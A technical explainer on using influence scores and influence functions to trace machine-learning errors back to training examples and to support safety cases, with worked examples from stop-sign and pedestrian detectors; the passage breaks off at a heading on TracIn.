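# Using influential training examples to debug a machine-learning model and support its safety assurance

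## What influential training examples are and what safety assurance asks for

An influential training example is an item in a machine-learning model's training data, such as a labelled photograph, a patient record or a passage of text, whose removal would noticeably change the model's predictions. Engineers look for such examples to find out why a model made a mistake. The cause may be a wrong label, a pattern that holds in the data but has no valid connection with the task, or data from a setting unlike the one in which the model works. The idea comes from statistics, where the standard measures of a single data point's effect on a regression go back to the 1970s. It is also useful to safety engineers, because anyone who puts a model into a car or a hospital has to give reasons for trusting it, and a record of how engineers traced and repaired a fault can be one of those reasons.

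### How a model learns from examples

Most of this work concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with correct outputs, called labels. For a road-sign recogniser, the input is an image and the label is the name of the sign. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as learning a function that approximates the unknown function connecting inputs to labels. A single frame from an HD video camera holds over six million numbers, so nobody can write such a function by hand. Developers choose a general form of function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer adjusts these until the outputs fit the labels.

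A loss function measures the misfit on each example. It is low when the output is close to the label and high when it is far off. With $\theta$ for the parameters and $z_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ training examples, training looks for the parameters that make the average loss smallest:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

The search relies on the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. If an entry is positive, the computer lowers that parameter slightly to reduce the loss, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. Practitioners hope the trained model will also work on inputs outside the training data, which they call generalisation.

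Each training example has its own gradient, which pushes the parameters in a particular direction. At a minimum of the training loss, these gradients average to zero, although most of them are individually nonzero. Large neural networks seldom stop exactly at a minimum, so their average gradient is only approximately zero. Removing an example removes its gradient from the average, so the parameters settle at different values.

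The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* illustrates this with the average income of ten people in the street. An average is a model with one parameter. Suppose nine of the ten earn 30,000 a year and the tenth earns 330,000. The mean is 60,000. Removing the tenth person lowers it to 30,000, while removing any one of the others raises it to about 63,300. The median stays at 30,000 whoever is removed. The mean minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error, so the same person has a very large influence under one loss function and none under the other. It therefore makes little sense to call an example influential without naming the model and how it was trained.

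### What the model would have predicted otherwise

The question behind all of this is a counterfactual one: what would the model predict if this example had been missing from its training data? Leave-one-out retraining answers it directly. One removes the example, trains again and compares the two models. If $\hat{y}_k$ is the original prediction for case $k$ and $\hat{y}_k^{(-i)}$ the prediction after training without example $i$, the influence of that example on the one prediction is

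$$\left|\hat{y}_k - \hat{y}_k^{(-i)}\right|$$

and its influence on the model overall is the average of this quantity over all cases. An example can matter a great deal for one prediction and hardly at all on average, so anyone who uses the method has to say which prediction, or which set of predictions, they are tracing. The usual name for it is the query.

For debugging it helps to know the direction of the change as well as its size. An influence score therefore compares the loss on the query after removal with the loss before:

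$$\text{score}_i = L(\text{query}, \hat{\theta}_{-i}) - L(\text{query}, \hat{\theta})$$

A positive score means that the prediction would be worse without the example, so the example is helpful, while a negative score means that the prediction would improve, so the example is harmful. A harmful example can still be correctly labelled. For instance, a photograph of a rare sign may raise the loss on a common sign that looks similar, and deleting the photograph would only move the error to the rare sign.

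*Influential Instances* measures how much each of 222 penguins influences a model that predicts a bird's sex from its body measurements. This took one round of training on all the birds and 222 more with one bird left out each time. Removing the most influential penguin changed the predicted probability of "female" by 1.2 percentage points on average, a fair amount for one bird in 222. The chapter then fits a small decision tree to the influence values to find out what the influential birds have in common, which is more informative than a list of the top ten. For one chosen prediction, they were mostly heavy birds with deep bills. The practical advice is to check the most influential examples for errors first, since errors there do the most harm.

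Retraining the model once for each training example is practical for the penguin data. For a model that takes a day to train and has 1,000 training examples, this would take almost three years on one machine, and modern training sets are far larger. Influence functions avoid the retraining by approximating its result from the gradients and curvature of the loss.

### Residual, leverage and Cook's distance

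A training example can be unusual without being influential. An outlier, such as a 5 kg newborn in a dataset of ordinary newborns, lies far from the rest of the data, but its effect on the model also depends on its label. If a straight line fitted to the other babies already predicts the heavy baby's label correctly, removing that baby from the data doesn't change the line.

Regression analysis has separate terms for these two properties. The residual is the gap between the value somebody observed and the value on the fitted line. Leverage describes how unusual a point's inputs are, and hence how strongly the point can pull the line towards itself. It runs from 0 to 1. In 1977 the American statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced a measure that combines the two, now known as Cook's distance:

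$$D_i = \frac{\sum_{j}\left(\hat{y}_j - \hat{y}_j^{(-i)}\right)^2}{p \cdot \text{MSE}} = \frac{e_i^2}{p \cdot \text{MSE}} \cdot \frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the number of fitted coefficients, MSE the mean squared error of the regression, $e_i$ the residual and $h_i$ the leverage. The left-hand form is leave-one-out retraining again, since it adds up the squared changes in all predictions when point $i$ is removed. The right-hand form gives the same number from a single fit. It also shows why a large residual alone does not make a point influential. For the same residual, a point with a leverage of 0.5 has about sixteen times the Cook's distance of a point with a leverage of 0.1. The heavy baby on the line has high leverage and no residual, so its distance is zero.

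Statisticians disagree about the value at which a point becomes suspicious, but a simple rule is to check anything above 1. The measurement may be wrong, or it may be correct and lie in a region where the analyst ought to collect more data. Both outcomes matter for safety, and a correct record of a rare and dangerous situation should especially not be deleted. The formula does not apply to every machine-learning model, because the mean squared error has no useful meaning for many classifiers, but one can still compare predictions with and without a point.

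### Feature importance and prototypes

Feature importance is by far the most popular approach in research on explaining models, according to McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. It keeps the trained model fixed and identifies the parts of the input, such as pixels or table columns, that affected the output. One way to do this is to cover one patch of an image after another and record how the predicted probability changes. An influence analysis keeps the input fixed and varies the training data to identify which training examples, such as photographs or patient records, affected the output.

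*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) describes a case that shows why the difference matters when repairing a model. Researchers had built a model to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia, and one of its rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The rule was true of the data because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and had done better as a result. Feature importance would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, which is enough to alarm a doctor. Tracing the prediction to its training examples should lead to the records of asthma patients who recovered, where the doctor could find the explanation if the records include treatment. Those records need no correction, but using them to decide who needs treatment is a mistake because the treatment produced the good outcomes.

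Prototypes are more like influential examples, since they too are examples from the data. The survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) lists them beside influential examples and describes them as cases that the model predicts well, whereas "criticisms" are cases that it predicts badly. A prototype gives a clinician a typical patient for comparison, but it may have had little effect on the model. If a training set contains a thousand near-identical photographs of a clean stop sign in daylight, any one of them could serve as a prototype, but removing it would change almost nothing because the other 999 have the same effect on the model.

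### Assurance as justified confidence

McDermid and colleagues describe assurance as "justified confidence" in a system. Assurance requires developers to support their confidence in a model with reasons that a regulator, an accident investigator or a hospital can examine and dispute. Safety engineers have a settled vocabulary for presenting those reasons.

Safety assurance begins with hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction without stopping. A safety requirement is a stated condition that the system, or a part of it, must meet to keep a known hazard under control. Verification means showing that the model meets its requirements. Validation here means showing that the requirements are the right ones. (Machine-learning developers also use "validation data" to mean data for tuning a model, which often causes confusion.) A stop-sign detector might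 pass every verification test and still be unsafe because the engineers specified a detection distance that is too short for braking on a wet road. Work on the training data cannot fix this failure of validation.

A safety case brings the reasons and the evidence together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of a safety case as an orderly argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for a detector on British roads therefore does not extend to German roads.

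Engineers can check conventional software line by line against a written specification, but this is usually impossible for machine learning. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) gives two reasons. There is no clear specification written in advance to judge the model against, and people cannot read the trained model to find out what it does. According to Paterson and colleagues, representative data sets have replaced the detailed specification, and the model learns its behaviour from them. A training set therefore deserves the kind of scrutiny that engineers give to a specification. No one can examine a million images that carefully, but influence scores offer a way to find the few hundred that matter for a particular behaviour.

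### The stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is guidance from the University of York on building a safety case for a machine-learning component, and its first version appeared in February 2021. The university's launch announcement, *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), states that anyone assuring the safety of a system that uses machine learning must first establish justified confidence in the machine learning. The AMLAS process has six stages, which run alongside development. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a detailed hypothetical example, a detector that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car.

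| Stage | What the engineers do | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system | Detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements assurance | Turn these into measurable requirements for the model and validate them | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
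| 3. Data management | State what the data must contain, collect it and check it | Remove signs that do not occur in the UK from images taken in Germany |
| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models, choose one and record the reasons | Weigh missed signs against false alarms |
| 5. Model verification | Test the chosen model independently of its developers | Find the density of fog at which the model no longer meets the requirement |
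| 6. Model deployment | Integrate the model, test it in place and monitor it | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

Mean average precision is a single score that falls when the detector misses signs, reports signs that are not there or draws its boxes in the wrong place. After a poor result in verification, the team may go back to the data, or even to the requirements, so the stages do not run strictly in order.

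Researchers have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, to a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis and, in a study with Hawkins himself as first author, to wildfire alerts. Paterson and colleagues cite this work as "some evidence of applicability". That modest claim is probably right, since these applications show that teams can complete the process, but not that their components fail less often. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to justify data requirements from a safety point of view. AMLAS mainly addresses conventional supervised models such as image classifiers, rather than large language models.

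### From a failed prediction to a safety claim

One reason to keep examining a model after it has passed independent tests is that there are usually too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Hawkins and colleagues consider a recogniser for 43 kinds of road sign and vary only the time of day, the weather and how much of the sign is hidden. With seven, seven and eight levels respectively, there are already 16,856 combinations of sign and conditions, and real roads vary in many more than three ways. Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems.

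More tests would help with coverage, but not where the test data has the same fault as the training data. In the pneumonia case, data from more patients at the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule about asthma, because the hospitals treated these asthma patients in the same way as those in the training data. Good scores can also hide differences between models. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks for intensive care whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point and found that they gave weight to quite different features.

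When conventional software fails a test, a programmer can usually trace the failure to some lines of code. Hawkins and colleagues concede that with a learnt model it is hard to tell what to change, and they refer developers to the log of decisions made during training. In one of their examples, the team sorts the misclassified images, notices that many have bright sunlight in them, and collects more sunny images. This is sensible, but it assumes that the training set has too few sunny images. The set might instead contain plenty of them with bad labels, in which case adding more would dilute the problem without removing it.

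Examining what a model learnt also has weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods are often approximations that give partial information, and that presenting them as more rigorous than they are leads to unjustified trust. They regard influential examples as more useful for making a model robust during development than for explaining single predictions to its users. This suits the purpose here of letting engineers find faults that tests miss or leave unexplained.

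Suppose the stop-sign detector misses signs in low evening sun. The engineers take those misses as the query and rank the training examples by their influence scores. Among the most harmful they might find half-hidden signs with badly drawn boxes, or perhaps a batch of images from a camera that handles glare differently. These are only possible causes, so the engineers have to examine the images and test whether the suspected fault produces the misses. Depending on the result, they correct the labels or collect new images from the right camera. They then retrain the model, which changes its parameters, so the earlier test results no longer apply. Before the engineers can claim in the safety case that the detector copes with evening sun, they need fresh results from images that played no part in the repair.

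## Choosing what to trace, starting from the safety requirement

An influence score is specific to a query. Engineers who choose the query carelessly can get accurate scores for errors that don't affect safety. The safety requirement is the natural place to start, because it specifies which outputs matter and under what conditions.

### From the requirement to a set of errors

One example in AMLAS is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. Hawkins and colleagues turn this into measurable targets. The model must detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locate them to within 5 pixels, across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

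An accuracy of 0.93 is a property of a whole set of images. No single missed pedestrian breaches it, so the figure alone does not settle which errors to trace. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists what else the engineers have to decide: what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the person may be out of sight, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. He writes the result as a contract. Whenever an input $i$ meets the stated assumptions $A$, the output $f(i)$ must meet the stated guarantees $G$. The errors to trace are then the cases in the available data $D$ where the contract fails:

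$$Q = \{\, i \in D : A(i) \text{ and not } G(i, f(i)) \,\}$$

If the detector misses a pedestrian at 200 metres, that is a model error, but it lies outside $A$ and so is not part of the query.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a more exact requirement for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that its developers built and tested in a simulator. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames (half a second of video), the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. The event to trace is therefore a sequence with two or more misses, not an isolated missed frame.

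Engineers also should not trace every error from a standard accuracy test, because some may not be safety failures. SMIRK's tests count a detection as false when the predicted box overlaps too little with the labelled box. In one such image, the predicted box is too small but does surround a real pedestrian, so braking would have been right. The labelled box may also be wrong, because a single stray pixel below the person's arm seems to have enlarged it. Engineers should check the label of every query before they look for a cause in the training data.

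### One error, all errors or a random sample

Suppose the detector misses 200 pedestrians in breach of the contract. Tracing one of these misses makes sense after an accident, when people need to know why that failure happened, and Burton includes the study of specific failures among the ways to find underlying causes. The result is a hypothesis about one failure and supports very little beyond that, particularly if someone picked the miss by hand. A published safety argument about patients on ventilators has this limitation, since it rests on a single query. People tend to pick errors that are striking or have an obvious-looking cause, and 200 misses will nearly always include one. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) surveyed 31 model developers about debugging. They varied the misclassification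 at random from one participant to the next, so that no particular error would bias the results.

Tracing all 200 misses supports a statement about the errors in this data set if the team counts them sensibly. At ten frames a second, a detector that misses a pedestrian for three seconds makes 30 almost identical errors, which together count thirty times as much as a miss lasting one frame. It is better to count each run of misses of the same pedestrian as one event.

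A random sample of the errors is small enough for people to examine each one separately, and the results can be used to make estimates about all the errors. A larger sample is likely to catch rarer faults. If one fault causes a tenth of the misses, a random sample of five misses has a 41% chance of including at least one caused by that fault, and a sample of 20 has an 88% chance. Rare but serious conditions need to be sampled separately. SMIRK's testers report separate results for groups including running pedestrians, children and people at the edge of the picture, and the same groups would work for sampling.

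A random sample also represents only the data it comes from. Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent difficult cases, so a sample of errors from it would exaggerate how often fog or glare causes a miss on real roads.

### Loss, margin or the probability of the dangerous output

Influence scores normally measure a change in loss, but the loss is not always the quantity most closely related to the hazard. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph. In the invented figures below, removing one training image changes the model's misreading from 30 mph to 70 mph.

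| | Probability of 30 | Probability of 40 (correct) | Probability of 70 | Loss | Margin of 40 over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the image | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Without the image | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.61 | −1.25 |

The margin here is the logarithm of the probability of 40 minus that of the probability of 70. Measured by loss, the image has an influence of exactly zero. Measured by the margin or by the probability of 70, it is very helpful. (To keep the usual sign, one puts the dangerous probability, or the margin with its sign reversed, in the place of the loss.)

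The margin suits a requirement about confusing two particular classes, while the probability of the dangerous output suits a case where that output is hazardous no matter which alternative it replaces. However, this probability barely changes when the model is very confident. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible, but it cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1, a drop the margin would show.

For the pedestrian requirement, the dangerous output is "no pedestrian" when someone is there. SMIRK's detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence exceeds 0.448. Suppose that removing one batch of training images raises the confidence for a missed pedestrian from 0.10 to 0.30. The loss falls by 1.10, but the detector still misses the person. Removing another batch raises the confidence for a different pedestrian from 0.44 to 0.46. The loss falls by only 0.04, but the detector now reports the person.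 The number of misses that become detections is therefore worth recording along with the fall in loss.

There is no settled convention for which quantity to trace, so developers have to justify their choice from the safety requirement. Nguyen and colleagues let developers choose between the loss, the probability of the correct class and the probability of the predicted class, and found no statistically significant preference.

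Averaging scores across errors can undo a good choice of what to trace. For example, a detector might make 100 errors, of which 96 are badly sized boxes around pedestrians it found and four are pedestrians it missed. The scores below are again invented, and a negative score marks harmful data.

| Training data removed | Score on each of the 96 box errors | Score on each of the 4 missed pedestrians | Average over all 100 |
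|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk images with unlabelled pedestrians | +0.05 | −1.00 | +0.008 |
| Images with loosely drawn boxes | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.029 |

On average, the dusk images appear slightly helpful, and the loose boxes are what needs repair. For the four people the car might hit, however, the dusk images are far more harmful than the loose boxes. Missed pedestrians could be given more weight, but someone would have to justify the weights. SMIRK's developers judged missing a pedestrian to be a more severe hazard than braking for something that isn't one, but noted that the driver can still brake if the car misses a pedestrian. The driver has no chance to counteract the car's unnecessary braking. Because the two hazards are hard to put on one scale, it is simpler to run a separate query for each.

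### Images, patients, recording sessions or sources

The next choice is what unit of training data to remove, at least in calculation. Single examples are the obvious unit when the suspected fault is a wrong label. They work poorly for video because, as with the near-identical stop signs, the frames next to a removed one have the same effect, so the recording session is a more useful unit. In a hospital, the unit may be the patient, who can contribute dozens of scans. If the suspected fault lies in a camera or in one hospital's way of coding diagnoses, the unit is everything from that source.

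Larger units pose a different problem because they differ from each other in many ways at once. SMIRK's development data contains three simulated pedestrians, only one of them a woman. Removing all her images would mix the effect of having no women in the data with the effect of any faulty labels on those images. Deleting a whole source to repair a fault may also remove the only examples of some rare condition. A sensible rule is to pick the smallest unit that contains the whole suspected fault and its near-duplicates. Adding up the scores of single examples to score a group introduces its own errors, which the team has to check.

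Developers seem to want more than one example. Nguyen and colleagues found a significant preference for seeing ten training examples, which they interpret as a need for methods that score groups. Ten was the largest number on offer, so some participants might have wanted more. A preference for seeing ten examples also doesn't establish that participants wanted to know what happens when all ten are removed together.

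### Which data the errors may come from

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Development data includes the training examples and the validation data developers use to tune the model. Developers use internal test data to check each candidate model. They do not see the verification data, and the model is tested on it only once they consider the model fit for release.

Developers can trace errors in validation data, since they already base decisions on that data. SMIRK's developers used theirs to set the confidence threshold. It is less clear whether developers should trace errors in internal test data. The misclassified sunny images that led developers to collect more data came from this set, yet Hawkins and colleagues also describe letting the development process see it as "data leakage". The example and the warning are compatible if the team treats test images as development data once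 they have guided a repair, and tests the next candidate model on new images.

Developers are most tempted to use verification failures as queries because these include the hardest cases. A poor verification result may send the team back to the data anyway, so the difficulty is deciding how much the developers should be allowed to learn about the failures. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data hidden from developers because it is always possible to find a model that gets particular images right without handling the kind of situation they show any better.

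Influence scores make this problem worse. Suppose the limit on misses is 7% and the detector missed 80 pedestrians in 1,000 verification images. If an engineer deletes the training images scored as most harmful on those 80 cases, the repair fits the model to them, even though no verification image enters the training set. The repaired detector misses 50 pedestrians in the same images and appears to pass, but it might miss 75 in 1,000 new images and fail. The 5% result is no longer independent evidence, because the team chose the repair to reduce those particular misses.

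To limit this problem, the verification team can report only the condition, such as "children at dusk", and the developers can look for their own failures of that kind in the development data. Some information about the verification set still reaches the developers, and more does with every round. The cleaner solution is to hand over the failures, reclassify the whole verification set as development data and collect a new one. This is expensive because the new set has to be large enough to support the claim. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), also about pedestrian detection, links the size of the test set to the safety objective of the whole system.

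New images from the same drive would not be independent enough. SMIRK's developers put different simulated pedestrians in each of the three data sets, and engineers who had not helped build the model led the verification. Children appear only in the verification data. If the detector missed them, influence scores could not be used to find a faulty training image of a child, because the training data has none. The remedy would be to collect images of children for training.

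### What to write down before looking at any scores

If 3% of labels are wrong, 50 images picked at random have a 78% chance of including at least one wrong label. An engineer who inspects the 50 images scored as most harmful with no threshold in mind will therefore usually find a "cause", even if the scores are worthless. Writing a short plan in advance guards against this. For the missed pedestrians, the plan might read as follows:

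| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Query set | A random sample of 40 events from the validation data in which the detector missed a pedestrian within 50 metres in at least two of five frames |
| Method | A named influence method, applied to the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present, with fixed versions of the model and data |
| Number to inspect | The 50 most harmful training images, no more than one per recording session, mixed with 50 random ones so that the inspectors cannot tell which are which |
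| Finding that leads to a change | Missing labels in at least 10 of the harmful images and in no more than 3 of the random ones |

AMLAS has no document for such a plan. The closest are the development log, where developers justify their main decisions, and the verification log, where testers record their strategy and how they prevented leakage. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) proposes notebooks that keep each piece of evidence with its justification, the model and data versions, and a conclusion. The plan would fit in such a notebook, as long as it is dated before the scores.

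A team that finds only four missing labels under this plan may correct those four, but it has not found the cause of the misses. If it tries another query or method, it should write a new plan and keep the old one, so that an assessor can see how many attempts came before the one in the safety case.

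## Calculating influence scores

The plan for tracing the missed pedestrians has to name an influence method. The methods differ in what they need from the training run and how much computation they require. They also differ in what their scores measure, which is easier to overlook.

### The cost of retraining

Most of the methods estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining with less computation. Retraining once for each training example is slow even for small models. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) trained image classifiers on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labelled photographs, in 17 seconds each on one graphics processor. Training on the full set would take about twice as long, so retraining once without each photograph would take about 20 days on that processor.

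A further difficulty is that neural network training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. Suppose that removing an image raises the loss on a missed pedestrian by 0.02, but changing only the random seed moves that loss by 0.1. A single retraining run is then too noisy to measure the image's influence.

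There are two ways to handle randomness in training. Averaging over many seeds estimates how the training procedure behaves with and without the image. This is more useful to a team that is about to repair the data and retrain, since its next model will come from a new run. Fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data shows how this particular model would have turned out without the image, which is what an accident investigator needs to know about the model that was in the car. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call this fixed version "single-model" attribution in *MAGIC*.

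### Deriving the influence function

An influence function replaces the retraining runs with a calculation at the trained parameters. The technique comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. Their method starts by slightly changing an example's weight, which is easier to analyse than removing the example.

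Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss and $\hat{\theta}$ the parameters that minimise it. Giving the example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\hat{\theta}_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$$

Each example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ altogether. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

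$$\nabla R(\hat{\theta}_{\epsilon}) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta}_{\epsilon}) = 0$$

Now write $\Delta$ for the movement $\hat{\theta}_{\epsilon} - \hat{\theta}$. If the movement is small, each gradient is roughly its old value plus its rate of change times $\Delta$. For the average loss, that rate of change is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around $\hat{\theta}$. The condition becomes

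$$\nabla R(\hat{\theta}) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta}) + \left[ H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat{\theta}) \right] \Delta \approx 0$$

The first term is zero because $\hat{\theta}$ minimises the average loss. The term with both $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ is a product of two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. Solving for the movement gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

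This is a Newton step, a jump to the lowest point of the bowl that has the same slope and curvature as the loss at $\hat{\theta}$. Removal, with $\epsilon = -1/n$, moves the parameters by about $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})$. By the chain rule, a small movement changes the query's loss by the gradient of that loss times the movement, so

$$\text{score}(z) \approx \frac{1}{n} \, \nabla L(\text{query}, \hat{\theta})^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

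Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight, so their figures have the opposite sign and lack the factor $1/n$.

The gradient on the right measures how strongly the training example pulls on the parameters. If the model already fits the example well, this gradient is small and the example's score is close to zero, even if it looks relevant to the query. Mislabelled and unusual examples tend to have large gradients. The gradient on the left shows which parameter changes would raise the query's loss. If the team is tracing a margin or the probability of a dangerous output instead, it replaces the left gradient with the gradient of that quantity and keeps the rest of the formula the same.

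The inverse Hessian between the two gradients in the influence formula accounts for the other training data. Removing an example moves the parameters only slightly in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because a larger move would raise the loss on the remaining examples. A gradient of the same size moves them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang show why the Hessian matters using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian the formula rates every training 7 as helpful for a given test 7 and every training 1 as harmful. With the Hessian, it rates many of the training 7s as harmful, because the model treats them as so different from the test image that training on them makes it less likely to classify that image as a 7.

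The same reasoning covers a correction, which is often the repair a team actually has in mind. Replacing $z$ with a relabelled version $z'$ changes the query's loss by about

$$\frac{1}{n} \, \nabla L(\text{query}, \hat{\theta})^{\top} H^{-1} \left[ \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta}) - \nabla L(z', \hat{\theta}) \right]$$

A negative result means the new label should help. The team can therefore compare deleting an image with correcting its label before retraining the model.

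### A worked example with five numbers

Suppose the training values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the model is their mean, 2. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient is the mean minus the true value and its second derivative is 1. The query's true value is −1, so its loss is ½ × 3² = 4.5. Without the 10, the mean is 0 and the query's loss is 0.5, a change of −4.0, so the 10 is a harmful example for this query.

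In the formula, the query's gradient is 2 − (−1) = 3, the gradient of the 10 is 2 − 10 = −8, and the inverse Hessian is 1. The estimate is 3 × 1 × (−8) / 5 = −4.8. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with 99 zeros and one 10.

| | Four zeros and one 10 | 99 zeros and one 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with the 10 included | 2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of the query's loss | 3 | 1.1 |
| Gradient of the loss on the 10 | −8 | −9.9 |
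| Estimated shift in the mean | −1.6 | −0.099 |
| Actual shift in the mean | −2 | −0.1 |
| Estimated change in the query's loss | −4.8 | −0.109 |
| Actual change in the query's loss | −4.0 | −0.105 |

The formula makes two errors here, which partly cancel. It underestimates the shift in the mean because the derivation dropped the term for the curvature lost when the 10 is removed, which is a fifth of the total. It then overestimates how much a given shift changes the query's loss, because it treats that loss as linear. The slope is 3 when the mean is 2 but falls to 1 when the mean is 0.

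Both errors shrink as the data grows. With 100 values, the value 10 contributes only 1% of the curvature, so the estimated shift is 1% too small instead of 20%. The mean moves by only 0.1, which changes the slope of the query's loss only from 1.1 to 1.0. The overall error drops from 20% of the true change to under 4%.

The accuracy of an influence estimate depends more on the example's share of the curvature than on the size of the dataset. In regression this share is the leverage, and dividing the estimated shift by one minus the leverage gives the exact shift. A very unusual record can have high leverage even among a million others. Removing 20 values from 100 is also as drastic as removing one from five.

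### When the assumptions fail

The derivation requires a smooth loss with a single minimum, and training that has reached that minimum. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. If training stops early, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and a Newton step along them would move towards a maximum.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small convolutional network. With that value, the inverse of a curvature of 0.001 drops from 1,000 to about 91. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore change how the examples rank, so the development log should include the value used.

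Losses with sharp corners need separate treatment. The hinge loss of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative doesn't indicate how close an example is to the corner. Koh and Liang trained the model with the ordinary hinge loss and used a rounded version only to calculate influence.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. An image model with a million parameters is small, but its Hessian has a trillion entries and fills about 4 terabytes, so no one inverts it directly.

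The formula uses the inverse Hessian only in a product with one vector, the query's gradient. A program can calculate this product, $s$, once for each query. Each training example's score is then the dot product of $s$ and that example's gradient, divided by $n$. The remaining problem is to find $s$ without constructing $H$.

The basic tool is the Hessian-vector product, $Hv$, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Automatic differentiation can compute it for one example in about the same time as an ordinary gradient.

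The **conjugate gradient method** computes $H^{-1} v$ by finding the vector $t$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2} t^{\top} H t - v^{\top} t$. The gradient of this expression is $Ht - v$, which is zero when $t = H^{-1} v$. Each step needs one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. An exact answer can take $p$ steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

**Stochastic estimation.** This is faster for large datasets because each step uses a single random example, or a small batch. It relies on a series that also works for ordinary numbers. If $h$ is between 0 and 1, then $1/h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$, so for $h = 0.5$ the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. The matrix version starts with $v$ and repeats

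$$u_j = v + (I - H_j) \, u_{j-1}$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the example drawn at step $j$. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps ten times and averaged the results, which took fewer draws than there were training images. The series converges slowly in flat directions. With $h = 0.01$ it needs about 460 terms to come within 1% of the answer. With negative curvature it grows without limit, so damping is necessary here too.

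**Kronecker-factored curvature.** Kronecker-factored approximations compute the curvature once and reuse it for every query, whereas conjugate gradients and stochastic estimation start again each time. They use the fact that a layer's gradient for one input is the product of the signal coming into the layer, $a$, and the loss gradient at its output, $g$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the curvature matrix has a trillion entries. The approximation replaces this block with two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one for how the incoming signals vary together and one for how the output gradients vary together. A computer can invert these separately in moments.

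This saving comes from assuming that layers do not interact and that $a$ and $g$ vary independently. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, relaxes the independence assumption. It keeps the principal directions of the two small matrices but measures the actual size of the gradients along each direction. Both versions approximate the Gauss–Newton matrix, a form of the Hessian that never has negative curvature.

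A cruder shortcut is to freeze all layers except the last and calculate influence for that layer alone. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this shortcut to run influence functions on a 56-layer image network, because the Hessian of the whole model required too much computation. The scores then miss any effect through the earlier layers. For example, if a camera's glare has distorted the shapes those layers respond to, last-layer scores may not reflect the distortion.

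### TracIn

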